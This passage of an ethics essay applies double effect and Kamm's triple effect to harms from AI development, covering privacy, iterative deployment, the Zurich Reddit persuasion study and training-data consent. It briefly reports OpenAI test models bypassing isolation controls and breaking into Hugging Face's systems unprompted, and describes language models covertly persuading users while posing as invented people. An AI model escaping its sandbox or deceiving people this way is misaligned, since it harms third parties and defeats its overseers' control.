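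FitzPatrick's reasoning suggests that the company intends to intrude on the couple's privacy, because it knows that they have not agreed to be recorded. A defender of the company could correctly reply that recording people isn't always a loss of privacy, and that the company needs only the recording. If the couple had agreed, it would have had the same file and they would have had no complaint. But the bomber whose evacuated city fills up again has a similar excuse, since he would have been happy to bomb the city while it was empty, which would have killed nobody. FitzPatrick still holds that he intends the deaths, because he knows that people are there now.

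The company might instead appeal to the exception for conventions. What counts as private varies between societies, and some breaches of privacy exist only because a law classifies certain records as personal. A firm that stores a customer's postcode in the wrong format could reasonably compare itself to the lecturer. The exception is much less plausible for a couple's argument in their own kitchen. Strangers could intrude on that argument even if no university or legislature had made a rule about it, and the company can't say that it would prevent the intrusion if it could, because it could switch off the recorder.

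The control view seems closer to what people mind about secret recording. Someone who found a hidden microphone in their bedroom would still be upset after learning that nobody had played the tapes yet. But the access view explains why it is much worse if somebody has listened to them. Both views may be partly right, in which case recording and listening are separate losses. Strict double effect would then count the loss from recording as a means and the loss from listening as a side effect.

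Theories of harmful use do not need to settle whether the loss of privacy is the recording itself or something the recording caused. For Quinn, recording the couple is direct agency on both views of privacy if somebody eventually listens, and on the control view even if nobody does. For Quong, it is enough that the safeguard could not have learned from the couple's argument without the couple. They would therefore have the same complaint against the company whichever description its lawyers chose.

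## Harms that supply evidence or prompt regulation

The couple's embarrassment added nothing to the voice assistant's training, but some injuries do help make AI safer. A death may show engineers a fault that their tests missed, or alarm legislators into passing a law that had been stuck for years. If a company or a campaigner counts on harm to have these effects, the harm itself may be a means to the safety goal.

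### What release teaches

OpenAI has for years defended releasing models to learn from their use. Two years after opening GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, it wrote that it had learned far more about safety and misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone. It had found that misuse often took different forms from the ones it feared most.

OpenAI later added a theoretical argument for iterative deployment. It now expects AI progress to be continuous. On that view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AI were instead going to leap suddenly from toy problems to transforming the world, a developer could only practise for that moment, and it would make sense to treat today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI says this is why it at first withheld GPT-2,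 an early language model.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the argument subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection is fair, because a company has still made a mistake even if it learns from it.

OpenAI's newer statements partly meet the objection. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman, its chief executive, still calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced and counts iterative deployment among the most important things the company has figured out (Altman, 2026). But he accepts a responsibility to minimise "local harms" as well as catastrophic ones, which means being cautious under uncertainty and relaxing limits as evidence comes in. By September, OpenAI had said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane,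 2026) that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Its Astra model had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use even within the company. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI still calls it imperative to build smarter AI but would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

The aim in these statements is for people to use the systems and reveal their faults, not for anyone to be injured. The death of Adam Raine shows how a fault can be distinct from an injury. The day his parents sued, in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long conversations. The model might at first give someone a crisis line number but, many messages later, give an answer it should have withheld. At the end of September, the company introduced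 parental controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the chatbot was unavailable, and receive a warning if the system detected signs of acute distress.

These safeguards came after a death, but engineers could have learned from long conversations alone that the protections weakened as conversations went on. Suppose a million people have long conversations with a model, it gives 100 of them a dangerous answer, and five act on it. All 100 transcripts show the fault, and the company would still have them if relatives had stepped in and saved all five people. In practice, anyone at the company may read the transcripts only because those five were harmed. But the company can hardly defend the injuries by saying that it would otherwise have ignored its own records.

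Some faults in a product show up only in its users' lives. A transcript cannot establish that a chatbot has made a lonely man dependent, because the evidence is in what he does away from the chatbot. But a company that wants to know whether its product causes dependence does not need to find any, just as a drug trial can succeed without finding side effects. The company needs the harm only if it wants something that harmless use can't provide, such as examples of dependent users to train a detector on.

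OpenAI also lists safer ways to learn. If risks become unacceptable in future, it may test models in secure settings, release them into constrained environments or limit them to trusted users. The minimisation condition gives it a reason to do more of this now. Before millions of teenagers tried a companion chatbot, researchers could learn a good deal about dependence by checking every week on a thousand adult volunteers who knew they were testing it. OpenAI's best argument for wide release is that such a trial would probably miss rare harms. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, there is less than a one-in-ten chance that any of the thousand will suffer it.

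### Kamm's party and Thomson's loop

A company might admit that it would not release a product unless it expected to learn from the failures. Frances Kamm's work suggests that the failures need not be a means, even though the admission sounds like a confession that they are.

*The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) describes Kamm's example of people who want to give a party in order to have fun. The party will make a big mess, and they would call it off if they had to clean up alone. But they expect their friends to feel indebted and help, so they go ahead. They give the party because their friends will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. Kamm's doctrine of triple effect therefore adds a third category, effects that people act because of without intending them, to the effects they intend and those they merely foresee.

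The example casts doubt on a common test for intention, which Kamm (2004), in *Failures of Just War Theory*, calls the Counterfactual Test. Under this test, a harm is intended if a rational agent would have a reason not to act were the harm not going to occur and all else the same. The terror bomber would have such a reason, but the tactical bomber would not. However, the hosts would also have a reason to cancel if nobody was going to feel indebted, and they don't seem to be aiming at anyone's indebtedness. The removal test is much the same, so if Kamm is right, it can show that a plan depends on a harm without showing that anybody intends the harm.

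Kamm uses the distinction to defend turning the trolley in Thomson's loop case, where the side track leads back to the five and only the body of the man on it will stop the trolley. She says the bystander turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five from the front. Turning it creates a second threat, that it will hit them from behind, which the man's body removes much as the guests remove the mess. She adds that the bystander need not look for ways of hitting the man. If the trolley were about to jump over him, the bystander need not give it the extra push needed to hit him, and could even try to pull him clear.

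Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, rejects this attempt to reconcile the doctrine with the loop case. In Liao's version of the objection, the bystander has the same reason to stop the trolley from hitting the five from behind as from the front. The bystander aims to keep it from hitting them at all, and hitting the man is the means to that aim.

That seems right, and Liao also shows that Kamm's evidence about intention is too weak. At a party, a man with a fatal nut allergy asks his mortal enemy to pass a tray, not knowing that it holds nuts. The enemy sees a chance to kill him and passes it. The enemy had not been looking for a way to kill the man and would not try again if the man left the nuts alone, yet he plainly intends the man's death.

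Neither Kamm nor Liao discusses AI companies, but the party case fits one kind of company well. Suppose a firm releases a tutoring chatbot so that children will learn algebra. It expects faults and would hold the product back if it could not repair them, but it knows that parents will complain quickly and that their complaints will help it fix the problems the release creates. The firm releases the chatbot because its failures will be instructive, not in order to have failures, and it would welcome a month without any.

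The comparison is much weaker for a company that releases a model mainly to find out how it fails, so that it can make the next one safer. The failures then supply the evidence the company wants, rather than solving a problem that would have spoiled some other good. The company has to rely on the difference between a failure and an injury, and argue that it wants to see the model give a wrong answer but does not want anybody to act on it.

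Kamm's extra push may be what outsiders should look for. An engineer who finds a fault and fixes it is like a bystander who tries to pull the man clear. A manager who tells her to leave a tenth of the users without the fix for another month, so that the company can count how many get hurt, is giving the push. A company that goes ahead with a planned release because it notices that the release will hurt people in an informative way has given no push, but the man with the tray of nuts gave none either.

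Liao doubts that the difference between "because" and "in order to" matters much morally. He imagines inviting a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant for the pleasure of his company, but only because the friend is sure to insist on paying. The invitation takes advantage of the friend even though its purpose is not to cost him money, and even if Liao is prepared to pay and refuses the friend's first offer. It would be more respectful to ask the friend to treat him. Users who discover a product's faults by suffering from them have a similar complaint, because the company could have told users that they were testing the product.

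### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested how well AI could change people's minds, in an experiment that depended on not telling those people about it. They ran it between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. For some replies, another model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. In some comments, the models posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers falsely told the models in their instructions that the users had given informed consent.

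In a draft paper, the team reported that its comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human commenters did. The team told the forum's moderators only after the experiment ended, and the moderators told users in April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but said the subject's importance justified it. They had read each comment before posting it, to screen out anything harmful, and they argued that their findings would help platforms defend themselves against malicious manipulation.

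The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher. It declined to block publication because it judged the risks minimal and the insights important. Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

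In most of the cases involving companies, the harm does not contribute to the plan, but here the deception was essential. The researchers could not have measured covert persuasion if the comments had been labelled as the work of a machine that had invented its account of being raped. People who came to the forum to argue with other humans have grounds to complain about the deception even if they never discovered it. If the deception was a harm, it was a means to the safety goal, whereas the users' later anger was a side effect. The doctrine of triple effect does not excuse the researchers either, because they took trouble to make the comments deceptive.

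The university's reason for allowing publication concerned Mangan's fourth condition, proportionality, but not his third. The secular version of double effect might still allow a fairly small deception as a means if nothing else would work, but there were alternatives. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without experimenting on its users.

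Researchers could also recruit people. Suppose they pay volunteers to use a chatbot for two months and tell them only that the study is about how people use AI. Whenever taxes come up, the chatbot quietly argues against the volunteer's view. At the end, the researchers compare the volunteers' opinions with those of a second group whose chatbot did not argue.

Concealment would be a means in this experiment too. But people who join a study accept that researchers may not explain everything until it is over, and a Reddit user who asks strangers for arguments has not accepted that. Consent to a study is incomplete if it does not mention the deception, and researchers who rely on such consent should at least explain afterwards what they did. Even with incomplete consent, participants have chosen to take part in the researchers' project, which the Reddit users never did.

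A study with volunteers could test covert persuasion without deceiving strangers. The Zurich team could fairly object that people behave differently when they know they are in a study, and that real manipulators don't ask for consent. The two designs would also measure different things, since people on r/changemyview have invited others to change their minds. But unless the team can show that a study with volunteers would have missed something important, their design is hard to defend as the least harmful way to learn.

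Experiments can also harm people who have no part in them. The Hugging Face incident in 2026 began as an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure the full risk. They bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The test required reduced safeguards, but it did not require harming anyone.

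OpenAI now cites the break-in as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. This does not make the harm a means, because nobody at OpenAI planned the break-in for that purpose. That defense is harder to make for people who hope for a disaster before it happens.

### Hoping for a disaster

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that the head of a leading AI company told him a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best case, because governments would then regulate AI. Disasters have prompted regulation before. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the following year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

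A campaigner who had wanted that law for years could be glad in 1938 that some good had come of the deaths without being glad that anybody died, and she would surely have preferred Congress to act without them. Double effect restricts what people do to bring about their ends, and arguing for a law after a disaster harms none of its victims. Russell's executive goes a little further by hoping for a disaster that has not happened yet. But if he sincerely believes the alternative is far worse, his hope resembles that of a patient who hopes the surgeon will need to take only the foot.

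If the campaigner had instead known about the poison in advance and kept quiet so that a scandal would follow, she would have allowed a harm as a means, like Sarah, who lets Billy slide under the trolley because his body will stop it. If she kept quiet only because she was busy warning people about a deadlier medicine, the deaths would be a side effect of her choice, even if she noticed that they would help her cause. An engineer who leaves a known fault in her own company's chatbot has a weaker excuse than either, because the company would be injuring people with its product, not just failing to rescue them.

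Deliberately causing a disaster to frighten governments would have the structure of terror bombing. Kamm points out that terror-killing raises two moral problems, one about the people killed and another about the people terrorised to change a government's course. She still thinks it is sometimes permissible. An army fighting a just war might kill retired enemy leaders who had unjustly started it, to frighten the enemy into surrender. Someone under attack might kill a soldier at the back of the attacking force if nothing else would frighten the people in control into calling off the attack. But these victims helped to create the threat or are part of it, while the patients of a hospital or customers of a bank that an AI system shuts down have no such connection to the danger from AI.

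Causing harm through other people would not make it a side effect. One of Kamm's terror bombers lacks the fuel to reach the children he wants to kill, so he bombs a nearby munitions building because the explosion will kill them. He is still a terror bomber. Someone who published a dangerous model hoping that criminals would cause a scandal with it would have much the same plan.

Smaller incidents may have some of the same political effect. TechSpot reports that OpenAI announced it was slowing development after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and others. The announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. In September, Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules and for companies to give prompt written notice when their models breach another organisation's security and reach its protected systems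 or data. He attributed OpenAI's new support for some Californian bills to the recent jump in capabilities, so the attack was probably not the only cause. Still, anyone who thinks governments need a warning can push for incidents like this to be published, which does not require letting anybody come to harm.

### Small failures now or large ones later

Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne set out the most developed argument for letting failures happen in their paper *AI Safety*. The argument does not depend on regulation, and they present it as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion.

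In the thought experiment, a rock climber is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. A fall now may break a few bones, but a fall from higher up will kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk. The parallel argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a safety failure, defined as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will occur. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be. The third is that safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. The fourth is that people should not do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that they should not provide the safety measures.

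Suppose an AI system will kill 10,000 people in 2028 without a certain safeguard. With the safeguard, the first failure comes in 2032 and kills a million. If nothing else differs between the two cases, the safeguard has made things much worse.

But Cappelen and colleagues themselves offer a counterexample. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should save it, even though the first attack will then be 15 times as deadly. An early failure is worth having only if it makes later ones less likely or less severe. Cappelen and colleagues allow that the village's destruction might lead the town to protect itself, which they say makes the calculation more delicate. The hope that AI harms will prompt regulation would have to rest on a similar protective response.

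Learning can also count in favour of safety measures. A climber who breaks an ankle may change her ways when one who is only bruised does not, so a later and larger failure might teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if the chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. This reply is unconvincing because it treats each climb separately, while people who believe in learning think that one climb changes the next. Cappelen and colleagues admit that they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks that only a large failure would end climbing, though they find the view naive. A useful disaster would also have to be bad enough to make governments act but not so bad that nobody could recover from it, and nobody knows how to arrange that.

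Some safeguards also keep a later failure from leading to a worse one. The authors mention handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips. They concede that their argument is harder to apply to such measures. Monitoring that can stop a model mid-attack is more like a handle than like chalk.

Double effect and the means principle raise a further objection. The climber who breaks a leg at four feet would otherwise have died higher up, so refusing her the chalk is for her own good, like an amputation. But most of the 10,000 people who die in 2028 would not have been among the million who died in 2032. If a developer leaves out the safeguard so that their deaths will alarm governments, it uses them to protect others. Cappelen and colleagues recognise that some moral philosophers reject the premise about never making things worse, but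 they think it "a bit desperate" to escape the argument that way. Rejecting the premise seems less desperate when the developer who would withhold the safeguard also sells the product.

The argument gives little reason to leave present AI harms alone. It does not apply to sterilised surgical instruments or maintenance checklists for aircraft, because these do not obviously make anything more dangerous later. Nor does it rule out developing an antiviral if an AI system is about to infect somebody with a lethal virus. Stopping a chatbot from encouraging a suicidal teenager seems similar. The argument would apply there only if safer chatbots attracted money that then sped up the development of more dangerous systems. That may happen, but the teenager has no duty to go without protection in order to discourage investors.

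## How much good, how certain, and with what alternatives

A developer may protect its teenage users as well as it knows how and still injure people without meaning to. Calling those injuries side effects shows only that the developer neither wanted nor needed them. To justify permitting them, it must also have a grave enough reason and have looked for a less harmful way to achieve the same good. Bioethics in Brief's *Principle of Double Effect* gives the example of a life-saving drug with rare but lethal side effects. A company may be justified in selling it because so many patients benefit. But if studies showed that the drug did not help most patients and that serious harm was quite common, the company should not release it, even though the harm would still be unintended.

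### How large a benefit?

The traditional conditions contain no numbers, but 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, written for people choosing careers, suggests some. If a harm is a side effect, benefits perhaps 2 to 5 times as large may be enough. If the harm is a means or violates somebody's rights, many people would want the benefits to be about 100 times as large. Those who care mostly about results might accept 10 times, and those with stricter views might require more than 1,000.

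80,000 Hours calls the figure of 100 a "rough impression of the literature", and none of these figures is a research result. 80,000 Hours also warns that the numbers assume certainty about the size of the harms and benefits. A consequentialist, who holds that only results matter, might use the lowest figure but should also allow for being wrong about ethics. In a survey of 931 philosophers that 80,000 Hours cites, about 24 per cent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, and about 26 per cent favoured deontology, which also recognises duties and rights.

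A harm can be a side effect and still fail the test. When the benefits are between 1 and 100 times the harm, 80,000 Hours also asks whether the people who lose out have consented, whether anyone is exploiting them and whether the arrangement is just. Its example is someone in finance who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 to a malaria charity. It estimates that the gift does as much good as giving $4 million to randomly chosen Americans, while an average finance job does perhaps $70,000 of harm. The benefit is more than 50 times the harm, but 80,000 Hours doesn't think that alone justifies the job. Someone who sells people mortgages they can't afford and hides the risk is deceiving them, and the donations don't excuse it. A hedge fund trader who wins money from wealthy investors is more like a poker player, because the investors know what they are risking.

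A chatbot user who has read a clear warning about long conversations is closer to the investors than one who has not. But 80,000 Hours adds that a friend addicted to poker may be unable to truly consent to a game, and the same may be true of a user dependent on a chatbot.

### A release in numbers

Suppose a chatbot has two million users, and long conversations with it will seriously harm about 200 of them in a year. All the figures in this example are invented. If each injury counts as 5 units of harm, the total is 1,000 units.

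The chatbot earns $100 million in that year, and a tenth of that, $10 million, reaches safety research. If the research succeeds, each dollar will prevent 0.05 units of harm, or 500,000 units in total. The chance of success is one in 20, so the expected benefit is 25,000 units. However, the release also makes rivals hurry, which raises the chance of a catastrophe by one in 100,000. The catastrophe would do 500 million units of harm, so the extra risk adds 5,000 units of expected harm. The net expected benefit is therefore 20,000 units, or 20 times the harm to users.

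At a ratio of 20, the verdict for anyone whose threshold for means is 100 depends on whether the injuries are a side effect or a means. If they are a side effect, the benefit is easily large enough, provided that the answers about consent, exploitation and justice are also satisfactory. If they are a means, the benefit is only a fifth of what the company needs. People whose threshold for means is 10 would accept the release either way.

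Suppose the company overstated the net benefit tenfold. The true benefit is then 2,000 units and the ratio is 2, which is at the bottom of the range for side effects and far too low for means. If the company overstated the benefit a hundredfold, the true benefit is 200 units, so the release does five times as much harm as good and is unjustified on any view. The distinction between means and side effects therefore matters only for ratios between roughly 2 and 100, and a mistake about the benefit can easily move a release out of that range.

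It is easy to overestimate the benefit tenfold. The effect of each dollar and the chance of success are both guesses, and if each is three times too high, the estimated benefit is nine times too high. 80,000 Hours gives reasons to expect overestimates. An estimate that looks unusually good probably owes something to luck, and people are prone to self-delusion and overconfidence. It advises particular caution when the person making the estimate stands to gain money, influence or status from the harmful choice, and executives at an AI company usually stand to gain all three.

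The added risk of catastrophe makes the calculation even more sensitive to errors in the estimates. If the company was right about that risk but overstated the research benefit tenfold, the research is worth 2,500 units and the added risk amounts to 5,000 units of expected harm. The release would then do more harm than good even if it hurt no users.

The ratio also depends on where the company counts the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe would harm people, so its 5,000 units could just as well be added to the users' injuries. That would put 25,000 units of benefit against 6,000 of harm, a ratio of just over 4, and the same release would pass narrowly instead of comfortably. A company that quotes a single ratio should therefore show how it calculated it.

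The example leaves out the chatbot's benefit to its other customers. That benefit may be the best justification for selling the product, as it is for the drug. But a company that relies on it is defending the product as useful, and can't also claim that the safety goal is what excuses the harm.

### Certain harm and uncertain good

Proportionality depends on more than the amounts of good and harm. *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness* (Cataldo, 2022) reports five standards from older Catholic manuals: how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how closely it follows the act, how certain it is, and how strong a duty the agent has to prevent it.

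One of those manuals, *Moral Theology* (McHugh and Callan, 1958), explains them with everyday examples. Someone who drives too fast on an empty road needs less excuse than someone who does so in traffic. Giving an apparent drunkard directions into town needs less justification than showing him where to find the liquor. A teacher who lets his class play a match he expects to end in quarrels needs less reason if a higher authority would have allowed it anyway, which is a version of the replaceability argument. Parish priests and policemen need more reason than other people to do something that will lead to wrongdoing, because preventing wrongdoing is part of their job.

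The chatbot company does badly by most of these standards. The injuries are serious and come directly from using its product, and the company has a stronger duty to prevent them than a stranger would. It can also be practically certain that somebody will be hurt, because it has two million users, even though each has only a one in 10,000 chance of serious harm.

A company deciding whether to release a chatbot to everyone should count the 200 injuries, rather than the probability of injuring any one user. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, discusses a similar problem for absolute rules, which he proposes building into AI systems. A duty not to kill leaves open how much risk of killing is permissible. If it forbade every risk, nobody could drive to the supermarket, and if it forbade only certain killing, it would permit far too much. Barrington suggests working out how serious a breach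 of duty an act can be expected to involve, and rounding very small expectations down to zero. He adds that the rounding must not let an agent split one certain killing into a series of small risks and then treat each as nothing. A company that assessed its chatbot one user at a time would be making much the same mistake.

All five standards describe the bad effect, and none covers how certain the good effect is. In the example, the research has a one in 20 chance of success, so it is very likely that 200 people will be seriously harmed and the research will prevent nothing. Requiring certainty would be too strict, because nobody could then justify any research that harmed others. But a chatbot company could injure 200 people a year for a decade before it discovered that the research had failed, whereas a tactical bomber can usually find out within days whether the factory is still standing,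 and call off the next raid if the bombing isn't working. The company should therefore decide in advance what evidence of progress it needs to see, and by when, to justify continuing.

### Risks to oneself and risks to others

Defenders of double effect sometimes point to dangerous rescues. A parent throws a child from a burning building, foreseeing that the fall may kill the child but intending only to save it. A company might say that it also takes a risk to prevent something worse and intends nobody's death.

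The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this description of rescuers is incomplete, because they intend to impose a risk of death even though they don't intend a death. A surgeon chooses a dangerous operation because it is less dangerous than the patient's illness, so she exposes him to the lower risk in order to save him. If such a rescue is permissible, double effect can't explain why, since the rescuer deliberately exposes someone to harm as a means.

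The chatbot company's intentions are better than the surgeon's in this respect, because the risk to users is not its reason for choosing the chatbot, and it would gladly sell one that carried no risk. The surgeon is still easier to defend, because the patient who bears the risk is also the person she is trying to save.

The company's users get very little protection in return for the harm they risk. In the example, each user bears an average of 0.0005 units of expected harm. If the net benefit of 20,000 units is spread evenly over eight billion people, each person's share is 0.0000025 units, 200 times smaller than that harm, so nobody could honestly recommend the chatbot to a user as a way to reduce her own risk from AI.

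The soldier who throws himself on a grenade also takes a risk for other people's sake, but he chooses to. The company could give its users a similar choice by telling them how often long conversations cause serious harm and what the early signs are. Users who then carried on would have accepted the risk, much as patients do. However, this would least help the people most likely to be hurt, because their illness may affect their judgement about the chatbot.

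### Asking before training

The minimisation condition requires a company to look for less harmful ways of getting what it needs. For training data, an obvious one is to ask users for permission first. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) studied the privacy policies of six large American developers in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* and found that all six appeared to train on their users' chats by default. Four of the six appeared to include children's chats. Excluding children's chats must be feasible, since the other two developers seem to do it.

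Two of the six developers already ask some of their business customers before training on their data. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, organisations that build on its models share nothing for training unless they turn sharing on. Some that do get free daily use of up to a million tokens (the pieces of text by which companies measure and charge for use) on the larger models and ten million on the smaller ones. This gives some idea of what OpenAI is willing to offer in return for consent. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a similar arrangement for coding sessions, under which every member of a participating organisation learns that it has enrolled. It mentions no payment, so some customers may share their data for nothing.

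Meta planned to train its AI model on European users' public posts and photos unless they objected, without first asking them. ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data* reports the company's argument that models which knew nothing of Europe's culture and history would serve Europeans badly. The privacy campaign group noyb replied that Meta could ask for consent, and that if 10 per cent of its users agreed, that would clearly be enough for a model to learn European languages.

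Even 10 per cent may have been optimistic. noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) surveyed 1,000 Meta users in Germany and found that 10 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women wanted Meta to train AI on their data. If 7 per cent of Meta's users across the European Union agreed, that would still be about 19 million people, based on noyb's estimate of at least 274 million users. But they would not be typical users. A model trained mainly on men's posts might be worse at recognising the harassment that women receive, for example, so asking users first could reduce safety as well as profit.

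But Meta can't use the low figure as a reason for not asking. Consent would be expensive because most people don't want to give it, and taking their data without asking doesn't remove their objection. Meta could have offered users something in return, as OpenAI does, or paid a smaller, more representative group to take part.

GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, made a similar choice. Its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) told individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot, that GitHub would start training on their prompts and code from 24 April unless they opted out. The change didn't apply to business customers. GitHub had already seen "meaningful improvements" from training on data from Microsoft's own employees, and it expected data from a wider range of programmers to help with more kinds of work. That is a good reason to want more data,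 but it doesn't explain why GitHub couldn't ask users for it. In GitHub's favour, it kept the settings of people who had opted out earlier, and those who refuse can still use all of Copilot's features.

Asking people before using their data for training reduces a side effect, and it also answers the complaint that the company is using them without their agreement. Securing the stored conversations can't answer that complaint.

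### Books, labellers and launch dates

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over half a million pirated books. Buying those books would have cost $10 million, assuming a price of $20 each. Buying a copy is different from licensing it, though, and an author who objects to AI training may object to both. If every author had asked for a licence fee equal to the settlement's payment of about $3,000 a book, licensing would have cost as much as the settlement. But the authors could have refused, and Anthropic could have decided which books were worth the price.

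For data labellers, the alternatives include counselling and shorter hours with the worst material. Suppose 50 people each read violent text for 40 hours a week at $2 an hour. To halve their exposure and still get the same number of labels, the company could hire 50 more people and give everyone harmless work for the other half of the week. The extra wages would come to about $208,000 a year, offset by whatever the harmless work is worth. An hour of counselling a week for all 100 people, at $30 an hour, would add $156,000. Together, these measures would cost less than 4 per cent of a $10 million safety budget. Limiting people's hours costs less when wages are lower, so a company that pays very little has less excuse for not doing it.

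Shorter hours would help only if long exposure does disproportionate damage. If 20 hours a week is enough to give someone nightmares, the company would have 100 injured workers instead of 50. It would then do better to have software remove the most obvious cases first, so people would have less to read.

A company may also adopt a protective measure but leave workers to pay for it. For example, Scale AI's option to decline disturbing tasks would cost the company little if workers who used it lost income, as Wen Tian did when she took low-paid leave to escape the explicit recordings.

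Delaying a release is often the simplest precaution, but it prevents harm only if the company uses the time well. OpenAI delayed Astra and probably lost some income by doing so. Meta had intended to start training its AI on Europeans' personal data in 2024, but postponed the start after the Irish data protection authority commented on the plan, and later set a date at the end of May 2025 (Ísland.is, *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans’ personal data*, 2025). The extra months gave people more time to object, but 27 per cent of the German users in noyb's survey had still not heard of the plan.

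Delay is also the precaution most likely to set back safety work. In the numerical example, waiting three months would cost the company $25 million in income, and research would lose $2.5 million of that if the company still gave it only a tenth. That loss matters if the research is urgent. But the company could reduce it by first releasing the chatbot to a smaller group of users at low risk, or by paying for the research out of other income.

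### How an alternative defeats the defence

Cataldo finds an early form of double effect in Aristotle's example of sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm. They can justify the loss because nothing else would save the ship, but they couldn't say that if they could have reached a harbour in time. The New Catholic Encyclopedia, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that an agent who could achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so.

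Suppose that limiting very long conversations would cut the chatbot's serious injuries from 200 a year to 40, and that income would fall by 2 per cent because some customers would leave. The harm to users falls from 1,000 units to 200. If the company reduces its research budget in proportion, the expected benefit of the research falls from 25,000 units to 24,500. The original version's overall ratio is still 20, but that figure compares it with releasing nothing. The company has to justify choosing it over the safer version, and it can't, because the original does 800 units more harm for 500 units more good.

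The company doesn't even have to reduce the research. With the limit, it would still earn $98 million, easily enough to cover the $10 million the research costs. The original version therefore produces no extra safety, only another $2 million for other purposes. The 160 additional injuries are still side effects, but of earning that $2 million. So an available alternative defeats the defence even when nobody intended the harm, because the company had no safety reason to cause it.

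The company could object that it didn't know about the alternative. That is a good answer if nobody could reasonably have found it in time, but not if the company never looked. Anthropic soon replaced the data retention requirement it had called essential. This suggests that a company's initial claim to have no alternative deserves some scrutiny, though it doesn't prove that the replacement was available at the start.

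Some alternatives would sacrifice most of the good. Withdrawing the chatbot would prevent all 200 injuries but end the income that pays for the research, and a small company might have no other source. Walzer did not ask soldiers to take precautions that would make the operation fail. A small company like this may still be able to defend the harm as a side effect, provided it has already taken the precautions that would sacrifice less and the research is as valuable as the company claims.
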